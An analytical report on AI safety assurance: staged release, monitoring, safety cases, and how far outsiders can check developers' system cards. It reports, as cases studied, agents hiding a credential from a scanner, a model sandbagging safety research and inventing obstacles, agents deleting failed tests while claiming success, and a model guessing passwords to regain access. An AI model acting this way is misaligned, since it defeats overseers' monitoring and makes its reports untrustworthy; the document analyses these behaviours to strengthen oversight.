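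Task gaming appears to be falling at the leading companies. Gray Swan, a start-up that tests AI models, found that GPT-6.2 Astra exploited gaps in the scoring in 0.8% of runs across 25 scenarios, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest rates, while Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash had a rate of 62.8%. Test recognition alone is unlikely to explain a difference that large, especially since Hsu and Arnesen found that recognition can make models do worse. But the low rates are harder to interpret, because peralice saw almost no cheating by Fable 5.2 in most environments and then found one where a single sentence changed its behaviour.

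Studying real use provides a check that does not rely on artificial tests. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the research organisation Transluce, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. It found severe cases of evading monitoring in around 2% of sessions and severe cases of misrepresenting success in around 2%, though some sessions may have involved both. One agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert and then reported that it had converted the tests. These are serious faults in a tool that people rely on, but they look like shortcuts to finishing a job, which fits Mallen's account.

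### What staged release and monitoring add

A developer can collect evidence from real use before most people are exposed to the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out three stages: testing in a sandbox, use by staff under close monitoring, and release to customers with protections against misuse and misbehaviour. Each stage helps only if the developer is willing to stop there, as OpenAI was when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

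OpenAI also withdrew access to a long-running model after the model misbehaved in internal use. It turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember instructions over long tasks. It also added a monitor that looks at the whole course of a task, because steps that are each acceptable can add up to something nobody would approve. In one earlier case, the model split up a credential and reassembled it later so that a scanner would not recognise it.

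OpenAI then replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One missed command would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop. It did nothing because it timed out, so the low severity was partly luck.

OpenAI restored limited access and reported on 20 July that it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards in several weeks. The attack on Hugging Face had taken place the week before. The report could still be accurate, because the attack came from a cybersecurity test, and good behaviour in one monitored setting does not show how a model will behave in another.

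Monitoring can also miss problems in the settings it covers. Zvi recounts in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* that when OpenAI's researchers used Astra for safety research, they noticed it abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that did not exist. In most of these sessions, its chain of thought contained no obvious decision to do badly, and the monitors did not flag the behaviour. OpenAI then tested Astra on matched coding tasks. It completed about 10% of the hidden requirements when the task was framed as safety research and about 16% when framed as capabilities work.

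Marcus Williams of OpenAI says there is no evidence that this was strategic, and suggests that Astra may treat such tasks as dubious but avoid refusing them openly. Whatever the cause, people doing real work found a problem that the monitors had missed, and they could then measure it.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya point out that if developers turn every failure that monitoring catches into a new test, and keep improving a model on those tests, they may keep selecting for misbehaviour that the monitor misses. OpenAI reports that improving its models on tests drawn from incidents made them safer in real use, so the practice seems worthwhile. But if the monitor catches fewer incidents, this could mean either that the model is safer or that the monitor is missing more of its misbehaviour.

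Staged release works best for faults that are fairly common and do repairable damage. Suppose a model is used for 10,000 tasks a day in an early stage and 100 million a day after full release. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 tasks will appear about every ten days in the early stage, so the developer can fix it before full release. A fault that occurs once in a billion tasks would appear about once every 274 years in the early stage, but about every ten days after full release. The rarest faults will therefore usually first appear after full release, when the most people are exposed.

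Harmful actions can also take time to notice. The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI did not find that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July. A monitor that halts an action before it takes effect avoids this delay, but only for actions it recognises. It cannot stop what a person does with a model's answer after closing the chat. A developer can withdraw the model after a disaster, but if the disaster is an epidemic, that will not stop it.

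## How evidence is joined into a safety case

A developer about to release a model has test scores, attack results and records of early use, each covering part of the risk. A safety case is the argument that leads from this evidence to the conclusion that the model is safe enough to release. Once the argument is written down, a critic can look for its weakest step, even if every test result in it is accurate.

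### The parts of a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI*, by Marie Buhl and colleagues at GovAI, lists four parts of a safety case. The objective is the top claim, for example that a release keeps a certain risk below a stated level. The scope says which system the claim covers, who can use it and for how long. The arguments break the top claim into subclaims and explain why it follows from them. The evidence supports the subclaims. A developer should also list what it assumes without proof and any doubts it could not resolve.

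Developers can easily leave out the argument and present only evidence, such as "No tester got a working recipe in 2,000 hours." In the argument, they have to explain why those testers were at least as good as the likely attackers, and why any harm that remains possible is acceptable. Until they have done so convincingly, reviewers are supposed to assume that the system is unsafe.

Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for a model that anyone with a free account can use. They define risk as unacceptable if the model has at least a one in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. The case allows for improvements from a year of better prompting and software, plus some further training. If the model improves by more than this, the developer has to write a new case. The figures are illustrative.

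Engineers often draw the argument as a flow chart in "goal structuring notation". Rectangles contain the claims and parallelograms contain the strategy for breaking each claim down, so a reader can trace the top claim to the test results that support it.

### From nuclear plants to AI

The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. In energy, petrochemicals and transport, safety had traditionally meant following design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that these rules did not encourage companies to work out how their systems might fail. Safety cases made companies responsible for doing so. They have since spread to defence, aerospace, driverless cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings.

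The top claim in a safety case has to be about the outcome. A company can still appeal to a recognised standard to support that claim, and *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* includes such appeals among the kinds of argument in use. But a developer that has fully followed its own safety framework must also explain why doing so keeps the risk acceptable. If the framework sets a capability threshold, for instance, the case has to show that a model just below the threshold is safe enough to release.

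Although safety cases have long been used in other fields, there is little empirical evidence that they work, as Buhl and colleagues acknowledge. Practitioners mostly consider them effective, but critics say they can give false assurance because an adequate case is very difficult to write and review.

### Kinds of argument

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of argument that an AI system will not cause a catastrophe: inability, control, trustworthiness and deference. The first three also appear in the later template by Goemans and colleagues.

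A trustworthiness argument has to show that a system will behave as well in use as it did in tests, despite determined attackers and failures too rare for testers to find. Clymer and colleagues suggest two ways to do this. A developer could argue that the system would cause a catastrophe only if it were feigning good behaviour until it had a chance to misbehave, and then show that it isn't feigning. Or the developer could examine the system's internals to find out whether it represents its own actions as harmful. Both approaches will probably need fundamental research advances.

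In a deference argument, AI advisers judge whether other AI systems are safe. The advisers must be at least as reliable as human experts, so the developer first needs a trustworthiness argument for the advisers. Clymer and colleagues expect that, as AI becomes more powerful, developers will rely first on inability arguments, then on control arguments, then on trustworthiness arguments and finally on deference arguments.

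They also rated 16 example arguments on how practical they are, how much confidence they could give, and whether they would still work for very powerful systems. None got full marks on all three. One of the best, externalised reasoning, relies on the system's chain of thought and looks less secure now. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed, quote the company's chief scientist as calling the ability to monitor such reasoning "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction".

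Whatever arguments a developer uses, it has to consider its systems together as well as separately. Clymer and colleagues recommend analysing each part of a deployment and then asking how the parts could cause harm by interacting. Analysing agents one at a time could easily have missed the July attack on Hugging Face, which many agents carried out together.

### Who reviews the case

In the process Buhl and colleagues describe, the developer writes the safety case, an independent third party reviews it, and a decision-maker such as the board or a regulator uses it to decide. A regulator may both review the case and make the decision.

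A reviewer may check every step of a safety case and still not notice that it omits a danger. To counter this, Clymer and colleagues recommend that outside experts write a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. The decision-maker would then hear both sides, as in a trial. The idea comes from Charles Haddon-Cave's analysis of the crash of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft. Clymer and colleagues want regulators to fund the outside experts so that the risk case gets at least as much effort as the safety case. They also want auditors to keep checking the safety case after release, and regulators to withdraw approval if new evidence invalidates it.

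### A small case for a chat model

The following example uses invented figures. A developer wants to release a text-only chat model to the public for 12 months, without giving it tools or publishing its weights. The top claim in its safety case is that the release adds less than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a biological attack that kills 1,000 people. The model is capable of helping an attacker, so the case depends on safeguards.

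| Subclaim | Evidence | What rests on judgement |
|---|---|---|
| The developer knows the main ways in which a chat could help an attacker. | Interviews with biologists and security officials, and studies of past attacks | Whether the list is complete, which no test can show |
| The filters stop nearly everyone who seeks prohibited help. | 150 people with biology training each spend a week attacking the product through an ordinary account. None succeeds. | Whether they are as skilled and persistent as real attackers |
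| Account monitoring catches nearly everyone who gets past the filters. | Staff plant 300 suspicious accounts. The monitors catch them all. | Whether the planted accounts resemble real attackers' accounts |
| The product and its use will stay close to what the developer tested. | Records of the tested version, a rule that changes need new tests, and weekly samples of use | How users and attack methods will change over 12 months |

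By the rule of three, the filters fail against at most 2% of attackers and the monitors miss at most 1%. The developer's experts estimate that 100 people a year will make a serious attempt to get help. They also estimate that if someone does get sustained help, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it leads to a successful attack that would not otherwise have happened. The added risk per year is then:

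> 100 × 0.02 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00002, or 1 in 50,000

The estimated risk is one-fifth of the limit. The 2% and the 1% come from the tests, while the other two numbers are expert guesses. If each guess is too low by a factor of three, the risk is about 1 in 5,600, which is over the limit, and the safety case fails.

### How confidence combines

The top claim is true only if all four subclaims are true. If the developer is 95% confident in each subclaim, and the subclaims are independent, its confidence that all four are true is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 81%.

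They may not be independent. In the worst case, the four 5% chances of error never overlap, so they add up to a 20% chance that at least one subclaim is false:

> 1 − (0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05) = 0.80

Joint confidence is highest, at 95%, when the four errors always occur together, perhaps because all the subclaims depend on one expert who is either right or wrong about everything. A developer that does not know how its doubts are related can claim only 80%. To be sure of reaching 95%, it needs 98.75% confidence in each subclaim. A longer argument with 20 independent subclaims at 95% each has a joint confidence of only about 36%.

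These percentages look more exact than they are. A clean test run that gives a 95% upper bound does not by itself justify 95% confidence in a subclaim, and no test run shows whether the list of dangers is complete. Someone therefore has to choose the numbers. The calculation is still worth doing, because people who agree with each step can easily feel sure of the conclusion.

A reviewer should also ask how bad things could be if the argument is wrong. Suppose the risk is 1 in 50,000 per year if all four subclaims are true, but 1 in 1,000 if any of them is false. With 81% confidence in the whole argument, the overall risk is:

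> 0.81 × 0.00002 + 0.19 × 0.001 = about 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000

This total is twice the developer's limit, and more than 90% of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. Even perfect filters would hardly change the total if the developer's confidence in the argument stayed the same. The developer would do better to find out which subclaim is most likely to be false.

### Layers that fail together

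In the example, multiplying 2% by 1% assumes that the monitors catch people who have beaten the filters as often as they catch the planted accounts. This is doubtful because staff wrote the planted messages to look suspicious. Someone who gets past the filters has probably disguised dangerous work as ordinary vaccine research, and the same disguise may fool the monitors.

The second number should therefore be the monitors' failure rate among attacks that have already beaten the filters:

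> Pr(both fail) = Pr(filters fail) × Pr(monitors fail, given that the filters have failed)

If the monitors miss half of those attackers, the yearly risk rises from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 1,000, which is ten times the limit, even if both test results are accurate.

The error from assuming that layers fail independently grows with the number of layers. Three independent layers that each miss one attack in 100 would together miss one in a million. But if one attack in 1,000 exploits a weakness that all three share, they will together miss about one in 1,000, and a fourth layer with the same weakness would not stop those attacks. Layers are likely to share weaknesses if a developer builds them from the same model, trains them on the same examples or has one team test them all.

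A shared cause makes errors more likely to occur together. If the chance of each individual error stays the same, this helps a safety case, which needs all its subclaims to be true, but weakens a set of safeguards, which needs only one layer to work.

OpenAI uses four layers of protection so that if one fails, others can prevent harm, limit it or raise an alarm. This is sensible, but at least two of the layers, alignment and monitoring, could fail for the same reason. Monitoring works best when a model's chain of thought explicitly includes an intention to cheat. A model that has learned to deceive people is no longer aligned, and it may also leave that intention out of its chain of thought, making it harder for a monitor to detect.

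Sandboxing could have a similar problem. OpenAI tests its sandboxes by having teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet or contact agents they should be isolated from. These models may find holes that people would miss. But OpenAI's researchers have already seen Astra do worse on tasks framed as safety research, so the company also needs evidence that the models are trying hard to get out.

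### The criticism from York

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Shaun Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan of the University of York argue that AI researchers have borrowed the safety case from older industries but little of its method. Engineers in those industries start the case when they begin developing a system and maintain it until they retire the system. They test how an aircraft engine handles bird strikes, but the main reason to trust the engine is the series of decisions that made an accident less likely.

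Most AI safety cases start with a finished model. Feakins, Habli and Morgan want them to cover earlier choices, such as whether to change the training data so that the model learns less about weapons. Before building a new kind of model, managers could also consider whether its reasoning will be harder to read. The decision to build it is very expensive to reverse by the time the model is ready for release.

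Some of the criticism concerns the arguments themselves. The template for a cyber inability case by Goemans and colleagues includes the claim that the system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack. It supports this claim directly with evidence, but omits the argument that should explain why the evidence is enough. *Safety Cases*, by Hilton, Buhl and colleagues at AISI, argues that such cases can help demonstrate safety to decision-makers. Feakins, Habli and Morgan also object that it implies arguments about an organisation's safety culture matter only for systems with low capabilities. Such arguments seem to matter more for highly capable systems, since people who work with a powerful system they do not understand have more need to be careful.

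David Robinson, a former OpenAI employee who worked on safety transparency, has made a similar complaint. He thinks AI laboratories have far less redundancy and rigour than the nuclear and aviation industries, and says OpenAI tends to fix problems only after they appear (reported in Tom's Hardware, *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*).

The York team worries that AI developers will produce "paper safety", documents written to justify decisions already made. This is reasonable because a company can always write an argument for a release that it has already scheduled. The team's objection to risk cases is less convincing. They point out that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, and that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases, not to accompany them. Neither point shows that a decision-maker would be worse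 off for hearing the opposing argument.

It is also unclear how much of the older method AI developers could adopt. In *What's Your Context* (2025), Feakins, Habli and Morgan acknowledge that general-purpose AI can exceed the limits of established methods, which depend on a specific context. Engineers can trace an aircraft part from its design to the conditions in which it will fly, whereas an AI developer can document every training decision and still not know which of them gave the model a dangerous ability.

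*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) sets out York's alternative, which is intended for both narrow and general-purpose AI. BIG stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded". A balanced case considers safety alongside other ethical issues, such as privacy and fairness. An integrated case connects the social, ethical and technical parts so that people can trace who is responsible for what. A grounded case follows established norms, such as paying attention to context and matching the effort to the risk.

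Applying this approach to the chat model would raise questions that the four subclaims leave out. Monitoring accounts might catch an attacker, but it also means examining innocent people's conversations. The filters might block scientists more often in some languages than in others. These are good reasons to widen the case, but the developer would still need a way to show that the filters and monitors will not fail together.

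### Whether companies will make strong cases

Some AI safety researchers doubt that companies will ever make a high-assurance case for very powerful AI, meaning a thorough, auditable argument that the risk of catastrophe is very low. They think hidden aims are especially hard to rule out. Suppose a company may run at most a 0.25% risk of catastrophe over its lifetime, and that even with excellent evidence, there is a 3% chance that its model has a hidden aim. Its other safeguards must then keep the chance that a model with such an aim causes a catastrophe to at most 1 in 12. The company would also have to protect the model's weights from the world's most capable governments.

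According to the rest of the argument, a company that cannot make the case would probably carry on without it. Meeting such a standard might take many years, and a company that stopped for that long would fall far behind its rivals. Its leaders might also sincerely believe that the world is safer with their company in front.

The delays of 2026 do not refute this prediction. OpenAI and Anthropic accepted real losses when they paused training, but the pauses lasted only weeks, so they are weak evidence of whether either company would stop for years. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that on 30 November OpenAI proposed common limits for the industry, citing the competitive disadvantage of its September pause. Under the proposal, developers would have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before they build more powerful systems,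 starting with their ability to monitor a model's behaviour reliably. If every leading company accepted such a limit, each would lose less by stopping.

If a company would release a model regardless of the risk, an honest estimate of that risk may be more useful than a safety case, because someone who has to write a safety case looks for reasons to conclude that the system is safe. Feakins, Habli and Morgan discuss a similar criticism by Greenblatt, who thinks that safety cases make people reason worse and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper case collects evidence about risk throughout development. That would help, but only if the company is willing to change its plans in response.

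### OpenAI's guidelines

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It admits that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

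OpenAI's training safety guidelines address several of the weaknesses in safety cases. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for a Chinese financial news site, another member of the team has to look for flaws in the case, assess the risk independently and write a dissent. The training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. OpenAI also wants a plan for pausing every affected run as soon as a discovery, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the case.

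Other guidelines protect the evidence. Developers should keep tamper-proof records of what agents do, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They should also limit how often a model may recognise tests, and block further training if it exceeds that limit. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. An outsider could more easily check whether a company had followed these rules than whether it had met a promise to keep risk acceptable.

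The dissent resembles the risk case that Clymer and colleagues proposed, except that an employee of the company writes it. An employee knows the model better than an outsider does, but may be reluctant to say that the run should not go ahead. A written dissent is worth little if its author fears for their job. Korbak and colleagues, one of whom had co-led OpenAI's safety cases programme, say that their dismissal has made former coworkers afraid to speak, though their letter gives one side of a dispute.

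Zvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomes the guidelines and would like the board and technical staff to have vetoes too, since OpenAI has given every veto to senior management. He also worries that OpenAI relies on listing risks. Even if the company did everything on its list, he would not count the result as a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. This fits the arithmetic above, because a veto or a tamper-proof record can raise confidence in some subclaims without showing that the list of dangers is complete.

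The September guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, not use by staff or customers. They partly answer the York complaint about starting too late, but do not amount to a case for releasing a model. OpenAI's post of 18 November goes further, now describing safety cases as a process the company has introduced. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release to customers. At each stage, OpenAI assesses whether the combined protections are enough for what the model can do and what it can access. Its Safety Advisory Group and a committee of the board "may" review or oversee these decisions, wording that does not commit them to doing so.

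### What the public can read

Some arguments of this kind are public, such as Google DeepMind's case about scheming and Anthropic's August risk report. Neither is a complete case for releasing a chat product, because a complete case would also have to cover misuse and the other ways ordinary use could cause serious harm.

OpenAI's guidelines describe how to make a safety case, which is different from publishing one. In 卜's account, internal oversight bodies can read the safety case, and auditors get enough access to check it. The public is promised the findings of investigations into serious incidents.

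## Why outsiders cannot check a developer's assurance

Developers do not publish most of their argument for releasing a model, so the public depends mainly on the system card. The card Anthropic published for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 is more than 190 pages long, but a reader can check only some of its scores and almost none of its conclusions about safety.

### What a reader would need

To check a result, a reader has to repeat the test or find a flaw in how the developer ran it. Both require the prompts and the scoring rules, because changing either can greatly change the result, as it can with attack success rates. The reader also needs to know which version of the model the developer tested, which filters were on, how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's abilities, and what result would have changed the release decision.

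The Opus 5 card comes close to this standard for ExploitBench, the test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Anthropic states that it ran the benchmark authors' software on 41 flaws, with five trials for each, a limit of 300 turns and longer time limits. Opus 5 produced 99 complete attacks across two versions of the test, compared with 132 for Mythos 5. Another laboratory could run the same benchmark on another model. But an ordinary customer could not confirm the Opus 5 result, because Anthropic switched off its production safeguards for the test, and the public version of Opus 5 blocks this kind of work.

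Discarded runs are the hardest for a reader to notice. A model that fails 3% of the time has only about a 5% chance of passing 100 independent tests in a row. If its developer tests 20 slightly different versions and reports only the best result, the chance that at least one version passes all 100 tests is about 62%. A reader who saw only that result would apply the rule of three and conclude that the failure rate was probably below 3%.

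Reporting only the highest score can also be the cautious choice. Anthropic does this in its biology tests, where it runs several snapshots of a model to find the most that any of them can do. Readers therefore need to know how the developer chose which runs to report, as well as the score.

Anthropic discloses some unfavourable results, such as Opus 5 making up facts slightly more often than Opus 4.8, but a reader can't tell whether a company has left others out.

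### Scores and verdicts

Vishwarupe and colleagues distinguish between reporting a score and declaring a model safe enough. "The model refuses 94% of harmful prompts" is a test result on its own, but they treat it as a safety claim when someone uses it to argue that the model is ready for release, falls below a danger threshold or has adequate safeguards.

| Type of claim | Example | What a reader would need | What is usually missing |
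|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness test | The model refuses 94% of harmful prompts | Prompts, judging method, scoring rules, model version | Prompts, instructions to the raters, the reason for the threshold |
| Alignment improvement | Training cut toxic answers by 80% | Training settings, the model that scored answers during training, the test software, the original model | The scoring model and the test software |
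| Red-team summary | Outside testers found no significant help with weapons | Test procedure, scope, the threshold and the reason for it | The procedure and the reason for the threshold |
| Controllability | The model refuses 99% of jailbreak variants | Jailbreaks, the written principles used in training, scoring rules, model version | Jailbreaks and scoring rules |
| Risk summary | The model poses a low risk to critical infrastructure | Scope, method, the raters' qualifications, scoring criteria | A clear method and any independent access |

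Vishwarupe and colleagues rate reproducibility as high for a standard image-recognition benchmark, low for the pass rate on a safety test, minimal for a red-team summary and near zero for a conclusion about systemic risk. The most consequential claims are therefore the hardest to check, a pattern they call an "evidential inversion". They find it even for Mythos Preview, where disclosure was unusually good. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and two outside bodies published evaluations, but key parts of the risk assessment remain redacted and outsiders still cannot reproduce the results that matter for safety.

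The researchers wrote a position paper to persuade NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, to change its rules. The ratings are their own judgements, based partly on existing transparency indexes, and they did not try to rerun a sample of claims. Some of the pattern is also unavoidable, because a verdict that a model is safe enough combines many tests with a judgement about how much risk to accept, and nobody could rerun that like a benchmark. But a developer can still show how it got from the tests to the verdict, and the researchers find this explanation missing.

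### The Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what each discloses about its main model. Of these, 34 concern the resources used to build the model, 30 the model itself and 36 its distribution and use. The researchers asked 23 companies to submit reports, and seven of the 13 companies scored did so. For the other six, including Anthropic, the researchers gathered public information with help from an AI agent, whose findings they checked by hand.

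Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave companies an average transparency score of 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Six companies, including OpenAI and Google, scored zero in the category for information about the model itself. Most companies publish results of risk tests, but often without enough detail for an outsider to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, which matters because a model may do well on a test by remembering the answers.

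The average was 58 in 2024, but the two figures are hard to compare because the researchers changed the indicators, made several stricter, and added four companies, which averaged 21.5. Without these four, the 2025 average would have been about 49, so adding them accounts for roughly half of the apparent fall. Only 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74% a year earlier, which is a clearer sign of declining openness.

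The index is also a poor guide to whether a safety claim is true. A company can raise its score by disclosing how much water it used in training, and as Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) points out, a model can perform well even if its maker discloses little. The 2025 edition was still the latest when Exame described it in October 2026, so the scores don't cover system cards from 2026.

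### "Very low" in July, "low" in September

Two of Anthropic's cards show how much of a verdict readers have to take on trust. In the Opus 5 card, dated 24 July 2026, Anthropic assessed the risk of harm from misaligned models as "very low", though higher than before Mythos Preview. In the Opus 5.5 card, dated 22 September, it assessed the risk as "low".

Anthropic's tests suggest that Opus 5.5 is the less dangerous model. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that it achieved the best scores so far on the company's automated behavioural audit, which puts models through thousands of simulated scenarios.

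Anthropic changed the rating from "very low" to "low" because of what it had learned about other models. Its August risk report had already given the "low" rating, and the Fable 5.1 card attributes the change to incidents in cybersecurity tests. Some of Anthropic's own breaches dated back to April, before it published the "very low" rating, but it did not disclose them until six days after publishing that rating. Even a careful reader of the July card could not have known that the rating would soon change.

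The argument in the July card is mostly a comparison with Fable 5, whose risk Anthropic had already rated as very low. Anthropic judged that Opus 5 was no more capable overall, had no more worrying tendencies, and was not good enough at hiding its actions to reduce confidence in that judgement. It therefore concluded that the risk from Opus 5 was also very low. To follow the argument fully, a reader also needs the Fable 5 card and an earlier risk report on Mythos Preview.

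| Evidence in the Opus 5 card | What a reader can check | What the reader must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 is no more capable overall than Fable 5 | Scores on public benchmarks | Internal tests and the judgement of Anthropic's staff |
| In internal use, it tried to get round restrictions or gain improper access in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs | Whether that rate seems tolerable | How many outputs Anthropic monitored and how many attempts its monitors missed |
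| Monitoring found no sandbagging, overtly malicious acts or long-term deception | Almost nothing | That the monitors would have caught them |
| It hid its actions in tests more successfully than some recent models, but less so than Mythos Preview | Scores published for the earlier models | That the tests were comparable and brought out the model's full ability |
| Its awareness of being tested probably did not undermine the conclusions | Whether the precautions, such as using real company code, seem sensible | How much the awareness changed its behaviour |

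Readers can still challenge a developer's reasoning. For example, an unfinished version of Opus 5 was accidentally logged out of a service and tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. Anthropic does not consider occasional acts like this a significant risk, because the model was trying to complete its task. The attack on Hugging Face is a reason to doubt that argument, since the agents involved did serious damage while mainly trying to understand how a test was scored.

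Anthropic's argument for "low" is in its August risk report, which sets out eight main claims. One is that severe, pervasive misalignment that the company has not detected is "very unlikely". Another is that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists. One reader could plausibly take these phrases to mean 0.1% and 80%, which leaves a 0.02% chance of misalignment that the safeguards fail to contain. Another could plausibly take them to mean 5% and 60%, which makes the chance 2%, or 100 times as high.

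Anthropic also describes the risk differently in the two cards. In July, it rated the risk of "significantly harmful outcomes" that misaligned models substantially enable, while in September it rated the risk of "catastrophic harm" from misalignment. The company evidently treats these as the same risk, since it describes the change in the Fable 5.1 card as a move from very low to low. But significant harms need not be catastrophic, so a reader who takes the wording literally cannot tell how far the estimate rose, or what result would bring it back down.

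Outside testing does not fill this gap. Anthropic's launch post names METR among the evaluators that tested Opus 5.5 before release. METR (2026) had access for 10 business days, studied whether the model could speed up AI research, and did not attempt to assess its alignment. Anthropic's card appropriately cites outside testing for its conclusion about AI research, but a reader of the launch post alone could easily think METR had checked more.

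### Reasons to test lightly

A developer that wants to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability benefits from weak testing, because the model looks safer when testers bring out less of what it can do. The developer can get this benefit without cheating, by stopping the tests once the results are reassuring.

A developer's safety decision can depend heavily on a few test runs. Anthropic, for example, decided that Opus 5 was below CB-2, its threshold for help with new chemical and biological weapons. It skipped expert red-teaming and trials with people because it judged that Opus 5 was no more capable in this area than Mythos 5. The two models did about equally well on the automated tests. In one, Opus 5 designed RNA sequences better than three-quarters of 57 skilled human participants. This result did not put the model over the threshold, because Anthropic had described good results on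 such tests as a necessary but insufficient sign of the ability to design new biological sequences.

Anthropic relied partly on a small experiment to show that Opus 5 was weaker than Mythos 5. Each model had 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that would bind to one target and ignore a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 in its single run. An early version of Opus 5 delivered 17 unranked designs in one run and nothing in another, where it produced no output for the last eight hours. Anthropic blamed the model's habit of endlessly checking its own work.

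Zvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, objects that no competent user would watch a model waste eight hours of an expensive study without stepping in, and that what matters is what such a user could get out of the model. The objection is strong, because someone developing a weapon could restart the model or give it clearer instructions. Three runs are also very few. If the models were equally able and luck alone decided which run succeeded, the Mythos 5 run would have a one in three chance of being the successful one. Anthropic acknowledges that it has not run these experiments at scale, but readers cannot repeat them because the early version of Opus 5 is not public.

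A developer can also choose which measures to emphasise. If a new model is exactly as safe as the old one and the developer compares them on five independent measures, the new model has a 97% chance of coming out ahead on at least one by luck. Anthropic handled one change of measures well. It began reporting two new scores for the RNA test because they showed the differences between recent models more clearly, but it kept judging the result by the original scores.

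Anthropic's assessment of its models' ability to do AI research has become harder to check. The company used to rely on a set of research tasks that a model had to fail. Opus 5 beat the top human thresholds on all but two of them, so the company stopped relying on them. Its main evidence now is that staff used Opus 5 in their daily work and did not find it close to replacing them. It was reasonable to drop tests that no longer rule anything out, but outsiders cannot repeat the staff's impressions the way they could repeat a test.

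Vague wording also protects a company, because a claim that risk is "low" is as hard to disprove as a promise to keep it "acceptable". Companies also have little commercial reason to be more open than their rivals. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle of the Transparency Index, and Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but have little reason to aim for a high one.

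### Reasons for secrecy

Some secrecy protects the public. A full set of prompts for testing whether a model can help build biological weapons, together with the answers that scored well, would be useful to someone who wanted to build one. A list of successful jailbreaks would help attackers until the developer blocked them.

Secrecy can also keep a test accurate. Anthropic's partner Dyno Therapeutics has never published the sequences in the RNA test, so Anthropic can be fairly confident that Opus 5 did not learn the answers in training. If Dyno published them to be transparent, the next model could learn the answers in training, which would make its score less reliable.

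Commercial secrecy is harder to defend when it covers the evidence for a safety conclusion. Anthropic measures how much AI speeds up its own research, and uses the results to argue that Opus 5 is below the threshold for automated AI research. It publishes only limited amounts of this evidence "for competitive reasons". A rival could learn something from the figures, but without them readers must rely on the company's summary that the speed-up falls short of a sustained doubling.

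Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a way to keep dangerous material private without simply trusting the developer. Researchers would publish their evidence unless publication created a real risk, in which case a confidential panel of qualified outsiders would review it. If panel review was impossible, the researchers could mention the result but could not use it to claim that a model was below a threshold or ready for release. They would also have to state which version they tested, in what setting and with which safeguards. For evidence that is proprietary but harmless, a single qualified reviewer would be enough.

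The most useful part of the proposal is its limit on claims whose evidence no outsider can review, because it ties the strength of a claim to evidence that someone independent has seen. If this limit applied to system cards, Anthropic could still say that its private measures were reassuring, but it could not base a conclusion on them until an outsider had examined them. However, the proposal covers only papers submitted to NeurIPS, and a company can publish a system card on its own website. The confidential panel would also start with at most five papers per conference cycle, and many of the people qualified to sit on it have links to the companies.

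Anthropic's policy already provides for a limited form of confidential review, in which outside reviewers receive private versions of its risk reports. The public version of the first report under the current policy has an entire appendix redacted, so its readers cannot judge whether the missing pages would change their minds.

### When a safety statement becomes a legal matter

A court can demand records that readers of a system card will not see. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. His office had served the company with an investigative subpoena in October.

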